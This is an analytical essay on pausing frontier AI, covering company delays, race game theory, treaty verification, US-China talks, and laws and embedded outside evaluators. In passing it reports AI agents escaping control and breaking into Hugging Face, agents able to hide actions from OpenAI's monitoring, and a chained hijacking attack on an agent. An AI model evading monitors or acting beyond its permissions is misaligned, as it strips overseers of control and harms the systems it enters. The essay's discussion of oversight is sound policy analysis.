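Anthropic then postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. Amodei says this delay did not follow an incident. The company wants to use these six weeks or more to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress is too slow. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

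Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It also notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering lists a delay of "more than a month" among its risks. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, but it is unknown whether it will make the model safer.

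The company pauses lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a long moratorium, but they show that a leading developer can pause briefly and stay in business. The clearest improvements were in security and containment, where engineers had specific faults to repair. The evidence for better alignment is weaker, since GPT-6.2 Astra, released after the September pause, was no clear improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

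Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, once committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that unconditional pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The November delay shows that a company may pause without having promised to. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down, or a government deciding whether it needs a law, can't count on a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

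### Would less careful rivals gain?

Anthropic's reason for changing its pledge is also the most common objection to any pause that covers only some developers. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

In the earlier example, whether a pause by one company reduces the risk depends on how long its lead is. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead, and the same system would be one and a half times as dangerous in its rival's hands. If the leader alone waits six weeks, it still finishes first, and the risk falls from 10% to 9.7%. If it waits a year, the rival finishes first, three months after the leader would have, and the risk rises to 14%. If both wait a year, the risk falls to 7.5%.

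The objection is weaker if the rival is no more dangerous than the leader. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could control superintelligence, so for them it hardly matters who builds it first. If the leader pauses, its followers may also slow down, because some of them learn by copying its models. This is partly why Amodei wants stronger measures against theft and unauthorised copying.

Google kept competing in the autumn of 2026, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. So not every rival matched Anthropic's restraint, although the releases don't show that Google was less careful. A national law would bind both companies, which is Casar's argument against relying on voluntary commitments. But it would reduce the American lead over China unless the two countries agreed on limits and each could verify that the other was following them.

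### What happens when a pause ends?

During a pause in training, companies could still buy chips and researchers could still find more efficient methods. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year. After a two-year pause, a developer could immediately train a model with 16 times as much computing power as the last one. Without the pause, people would probably have seen an intermediate model and learned from its failures.

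This is a good argument against a pause that ends all at once. After a pause, governments could require developers to scale up training in steps, with tests at each step. Amodei's waiting period largely avoids the problem because it adds a short delay to each generation. Governments could also restrict the hardware itself. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres. Companies that expected a long pause might also buy fewer chips, although they would still need many to serve their existing customers.

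Public support might not last either. If a pause begins early and nothing terrible happens, voters may conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even if the pause prevented a disaster. They might then refuse a second pause when AI systems are more dangerous. Support looks strong at present, and Common Dreams reported that 68% of American voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill. But some of the opposition to AI has little to do with extinction. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions in November, and that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Cheaper power and quieter buildings might satisfy many of them. A pause that leads to permanent rules is less vulnerable to a loss of support than one that depends on voters staying alarmed, because repealing a law also takes a majority.

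### Do established companies benefit?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's proposals would let the leading companies write rules that only they could afford to follow. He has a point about licences, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over far more customers. The Sanders and Casar pause could also protect established companies, because they could presumably keep selling their existing models while newcomers could not train competing ones. A law modelled on Anthropic's waiting period, which applies only to models that advance the frontier, would instead delay the leader and let a company that was catching up continue.

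Amodei has a financial interest in how people see Anthropic. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before his second essay. They rose about 7% on the day he announced the training delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. His interest is a good reason for someone else to decide when a pause should end, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. Le Pogam objects to that as well, calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

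## Could rival countries agree on limits and check them?

A law that makes every American developer wait would not bind developers in China. Two governments might both prefer mutual caution and still race, because neither can count on the other to be cautious. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why. The table below uses made-up payoffs, with country A's listed first in each cell and country B's second.

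| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So in this "prisoner's dilemma", both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were cautious.

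Even imperfect inspections can remove the incentive to cheat if they give warning in time. Suppose the countries agree to be cautious, and each has a chance p of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. Cheating then yields 4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, or 4 − 2p, on average. That is less than the 3 each gets when both stay cautious, whenever p is above one half.

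The payoffs also depend on how dangerous leaders think AI is. If they thought that even the winner of a race would probably face disaster, racing alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each country would then prefer caution as long as the other was cautious. It would race only if it feared the other would, so reassurance might be enough to stop the race. President Trump seems to have the first table in mind. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI of any kind.

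### More rivals, more enmity, less safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race with more than two choices in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

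If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With μ at 1, two teams with full enmity (e = 1) choose 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, both choose perfect safety. A larger μ also makes the race safer.

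More surprisingly, the danger is greater when every team's capability is public. The second-placed team can then see exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win, so the leader has to cut its own safety enough to stay ahead. At full enmity, the leader's level of safety can be no higher than the size of its lead. With two teams, the lead averages a third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. With five, it averages a sixth, and the chance rises to 83%.

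Inspections could still help, even though they give rivals information about each other, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Those teams race harder when they know who is ahead, but countries with an agreement could stop racing if they knew their rivals were keeping it. Inspectors should therefore confirm that a country is within the limit while revealing as little as possible about how good its technology is. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything. If a runner-up could still do well, teams would have less reason to skimp on safety.

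### How could inspectors check a limit?

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For AI, it usually starts with computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes ten methods and ways to evade each. Most verification methods fall under five broad approaches.

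| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Chips that go missing between the factory and a declared data centre | Smuggled chips, old stock, and what a counted chip is computing | Factory and sales records exist, but there is no shared international register |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared hardware, or work that doesn't match a declaration | Secret sites, and violations hidden in software that inspectors may not see | Counting could start soon; checking the work without exposing secrets needs more research |
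| On-chip and network measurements | A chip's location, how hard it is working, and traffic typical of large training runs | Chips without the feature, tampering, and training that looks like ordinary use | Location checks exist; tamper-proof records of a chip's work are still experimental |
| Intelligence gathering | Large buildings, power lines, cooling equipment and unusual purchases | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of a visible one | In use now |
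| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, banned research and false records | Small, loyal teams, and countries where informants face prison | Available now, but nobody can rely on one coming forward |

An inventory of AI chips could miss many that were smuggled. The Center for a New American Security estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips need only a megawatt or two of power, so the building that houses them would be hard to tell from a factory in satellite images.

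Measurements on the chips could fill part of this gap. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach a server. Recognising forbidden work is harder. Training on enormous amounts of text produces heavy traffic between chips, which a network monitor can detect. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. The owner of a data centre also has years of physical access to tamper with a chip or a monitor.

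For these reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), enough to make cheating unattractive in the first table. If a government could defeat all three by hiding a single building, the chance would be closer to 30%.

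### A treaty in draft

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a complete treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to a monitored site. People could keep using today's models.

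A rough calculation shows why the draft treaty sets a low limit on unmonitored hardware. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the treaty's training limit, but a thousand would take a month. A thousand chips is less than 1% of the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. The inventory would therefore have to be nearly complete, or other methods would have to find the missing chips within weeks.

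Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, two years from now a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes eight times as many today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. This ban is the hardest part to verify, because a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers, and inspectors would depend on interviews, informants and intelligence agencies. MIRI's team thinks the agreement would work if countries adopted it today, but concedes that technical progress could undermine it.

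### Treaty, sabotage or a protected lead?

The most obvious objection to a treaty is that neither government wants one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. MIRI's team accepts that the political will is missing but hopes a draft will help if that changes, for example after a serious accident. This is a reasonable but partial answer. Governments can develop inspection methods before they agree on anything, and they would have little time to invent them in a crisis, but a draft doesn't make a crisis more likely to end in agreement.

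Countries can deter each other without signing a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear-age idea of mutual assured destruction.

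Critics reply that nobody knows when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project may look ordinary until it is too late, and a government that strikes too early could start a war over a commercial product. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that rivals agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, begin with covert cyberattacks, and build data centres far from cities. These measures would make a war less likely and less deadly, but a government still wouldn't know how close its rival is. Sabotage may also only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. Even a treaty might need some threat behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support bombing a secret data centre as a last resort.

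Export controls, the third route, are already in force. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep American developers ahead, and Dario Amodei hopes this lead will let them slow down. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. He said China had ordered few of them while it built its own chip industry, which he considered "probably many years behind".

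On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Trump has also suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

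The main objection is that controls make cooperation harder without stopping China from following closely. American models handled about 70% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the autumn of 2025 but only about 30% a year later, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. That shift mostly reflects low prices, so it is weak evidence of who has the strongest model. American security agencies also accuse Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training on their answers, and chip controls cannot prevent that. Supporters can reply that the gap would be even smaller if China had the chips, and they are probably right, because developers everywhere want more computing power. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to slow down, and Bessent's stated aim is to keep American labs "at the frontier".

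The routes can also interfere with each other. Tracking chips to enforce export controls would help treaty inspectors, but if the controls push China to make its own chips, inspectors will also need access to Chinese factories. A government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide or bury its data centres, which makes them harder to inspect.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

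Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave similar accounts, except that the White House used the term "super intelligence". Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks in September, and the two sides set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN.

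The channel could be useful in a case like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If American agents got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could use the channel to say it was an accident, and logs or other evidence would help convince Beijing. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House has not defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call. The September agreement does not limit what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

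Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, on 20 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. In its account, China says only that the two countries should guard against safety risks and that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

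The understanding may still discourage the most reckless uses, but its meaning is unclear. It could mean that a commander approves every strike or, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* suggests, approves a whole operation once and leaves the rest to software. Udinmwen (2026) noted eight days later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how it would work in practice. In a narrower precedent, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

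Trump went further than Bessent and spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", without naming any. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Routine military contacts also continue. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes two days of talks on crisis communication in early November and an accident-prevention memorandum that officials have been slow to finish.

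### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

China's government answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The ministry says AI affects the well-being of all humanity, so countries should develop it in an "open and inclusive" way, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Chinese officials have also warned against using safety to justify trade barriers, Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", and the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

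The complaint about containment has some basis, since Amodei proposed both cooperation and continued chip controls in the same essay. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes the problem from Beijing's side, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power.

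Beijing may have other reasons that it doesn't state. The Brussels Times argues that China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would halt the race just as China's advantages began to matter. If so, Beijing would have a reason to refuse even a fair offer. Still, China's leaders have shown some concern about the danger. The minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to prevent AI risks, and the government regulates AI strictly at home. Amodei's plan doesn't offer looser chip controls in return for equal limits, so it is unknown whether Beijing would accept that exchange.

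### What nuclear arms control does and does not show

The history of nuclear weapons shows that enemies can agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting missiles in 1972, during the Cold War, and checked it mainly by satellite. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each posted inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Inspectors at chip factories would do a similar job.

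AI is harder to limit than nuclear missiles in several ways. Unlike missiles, the chips that can train a dangerous model also have civilian uses, such as in hospitals. Hiding ten extra missiles gained a country little when both sides had thousands, but one secret AI project might decide the race. Someone who steals a model can copy it in minutes, which is impossible with a warhead, and run it wherever there is enough hardware. Biological weapons are a closer comparison in these respects. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

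Nuclear agreements also took decades to develop, and they don't always last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only the largest data centres, which satellites can already find, while engineers work on ways to detect smaller ones.

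## What can law and outside oversight of developers do?

Governments can regulate developers that work or sell in their territory without a treaty. They have five main tools for this, and most existing rules combine several.

| Instrument | Who must act | What evidence they see | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | The developer writes it; regulators, staff and the public compare it with the developer's conduct | The plan and a report on each new model | Fines for publishing nothing, making false statements or ignoring the plan |
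| Independent audit | An outside examiner | Records, staff, test results and sometimes the models | A critical report, then orders to correct faults, or fines |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | The developer, or an employee if the developer stays silent | Accounts of failures that have already happened | Fines for late or missing reports; compensation for staff who suffer retaliation |
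| Liability for harm | Injured people or a public prosecutor | Internal documents that a court orders the developer to hand over | Damages, loss of profits or a court order to change practices |
| Licensing | The developer applies and a regulator decides | Whatever the regulator demands before training or release | Refusal, and penalties for going ahead anyway |

### How the instruments work

A safety plan states which dangers a developer will test for, which results would be alarming and how it would respond. Once the plan is public, employees and prosecutors can hold the company to it. But the company writes the plan itself, and vague promises are easier to keep. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these plans concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate after one. Mengesha proposes a registry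 where companies and governments would file, in advance, how they intend to respond to particular scenarios.

An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a company ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model matters more for safety, but it takes more skill and access. The timing of an audit also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

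Regulators can learn from incident reports about failures that a company might prefer to hide. But a company that searches hard for failures will have more to report than a careless one. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and he then cited the figure in a lawsuit against the company, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look. American aviation reduces this problem by sparing pilots a penalty for most unintentional violations that they report promptly. Whistleblower protection helps employees disclose failures that a company leaves out of its reports.

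Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it. If a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point, it prevents $20 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the whole accident should buy it. But a developer worth only $500 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by just $5 million. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, and it is useless against extinction. Compulsory insurance could help with accidents that would cost more than a developer is worth but fall short of extinction.

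Licensing shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, who must show that a model is safe enough before going ahead, perhaps with a safety case. It is the only one of the five instruments that always applies before the risky step. It also demands the most of the regulator, whose mistakes either delay useful products or give dangerous ones official backing.

### Rules in Europe and the American states

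The European Union's AI Act covers the widest range of models. The European Commission generally treats a language model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk", though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers, including loss of control and biological weapons. They send safety plans, model reports and accounts of serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

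These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects that an order to stop using a system would hurt more than a fine, according to *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026).

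The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their summer break-ins because the Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both for more information about how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

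The Act may have a serious gap. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, but the Hugging Face attack began during a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if courts accept this reading, the law would apply only after a model had escaped.

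California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and regularly summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in their own use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

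New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring independent audits. Neither the AI Act nor the California and New York laws require a licence before training or release.

### What can Congress pass?

Congress has several proposals less drastic than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July. It would require safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or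 internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An emergency order would be much faster than a lawsuit, but someone would have to recognise the danger in time.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, propose something closer to licensing. Their bill, S. 2938, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without taking part. Two other bills listed by Crowell & Moring, Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone.

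None of these bills had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But on 4 December the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Like the proposed ban, these bills also face a possible veto from Trump and will lapse in early January if Congress hasn't passed them. In September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

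Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act developed from a June draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, said that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the country fall behind China. Unions and advocacy groups replied that states had acted while Congress stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt to block state AI laws for ten years.

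In return, the draft would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These requirements are stronger than California's, though they would have expired after three years. Houchin's complaint about a patchwork is weaker against frontier safety laws than against other AI laws, because the strictest duties fall on a few rich companies that can afford to follow several similar laws. A federal minimum that states could exceed would give the country common rules without removing the protection state laws provide.

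### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

Trump's alternative is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. A false promise may still have legal consequences, because California's case against OpenAI is partly that its public assurances about safety were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the court agrees, companies will have a reason to keep their voluntary promises or make fewer of them.

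Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive that access. Six researchers got work laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may say what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the request was justified.

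OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Under an agreement of 16 November, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo did not give a start date, but the work can't finish before mid-March 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

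Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved, unless it involves the company first. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says none of the evaluators can read internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, which it expects to deepen.

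Approved staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which republished a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes that. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees who know where to look, and a legal right to speak would protect those employees better than a company's assurance.

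### Does oversight change what developers do?

Outside evaluators have found faults that developers missed. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses in its monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. The public saw only a broad summary of their 61-page report.

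Government testers have had similar success. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. The testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

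OpenAI invited both sets of testers, so these cases show the value of skill and access, but not of legal compulsion. Voluntary promises have a mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public conduct against safety promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model parameters from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

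Legal duties don't guarantee compliance. A year after the EU's duties began, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. The Act may already encourage developers to tell regulators about accidents, though that is a smaller change than preventing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

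California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, will test whether courts can do more, but no court has ruled yet. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

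The best evidence that audits can change conduct comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

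### Weak regulators and friendly auditors

The Gujarat result is directly relevant to the fear that companies will capture their overseers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and also runs a joint business group with it. Under the June draft in Congress, developers would have hired their own auditors from among organisations certified by CAISI. Certification might keep out incompetent auditors, but lenient ones would still be more likely to be hired again. Legislators could avoid this by letting the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. The regulator could still become too close to the industry, which is a reason to publish the auditors' reports.

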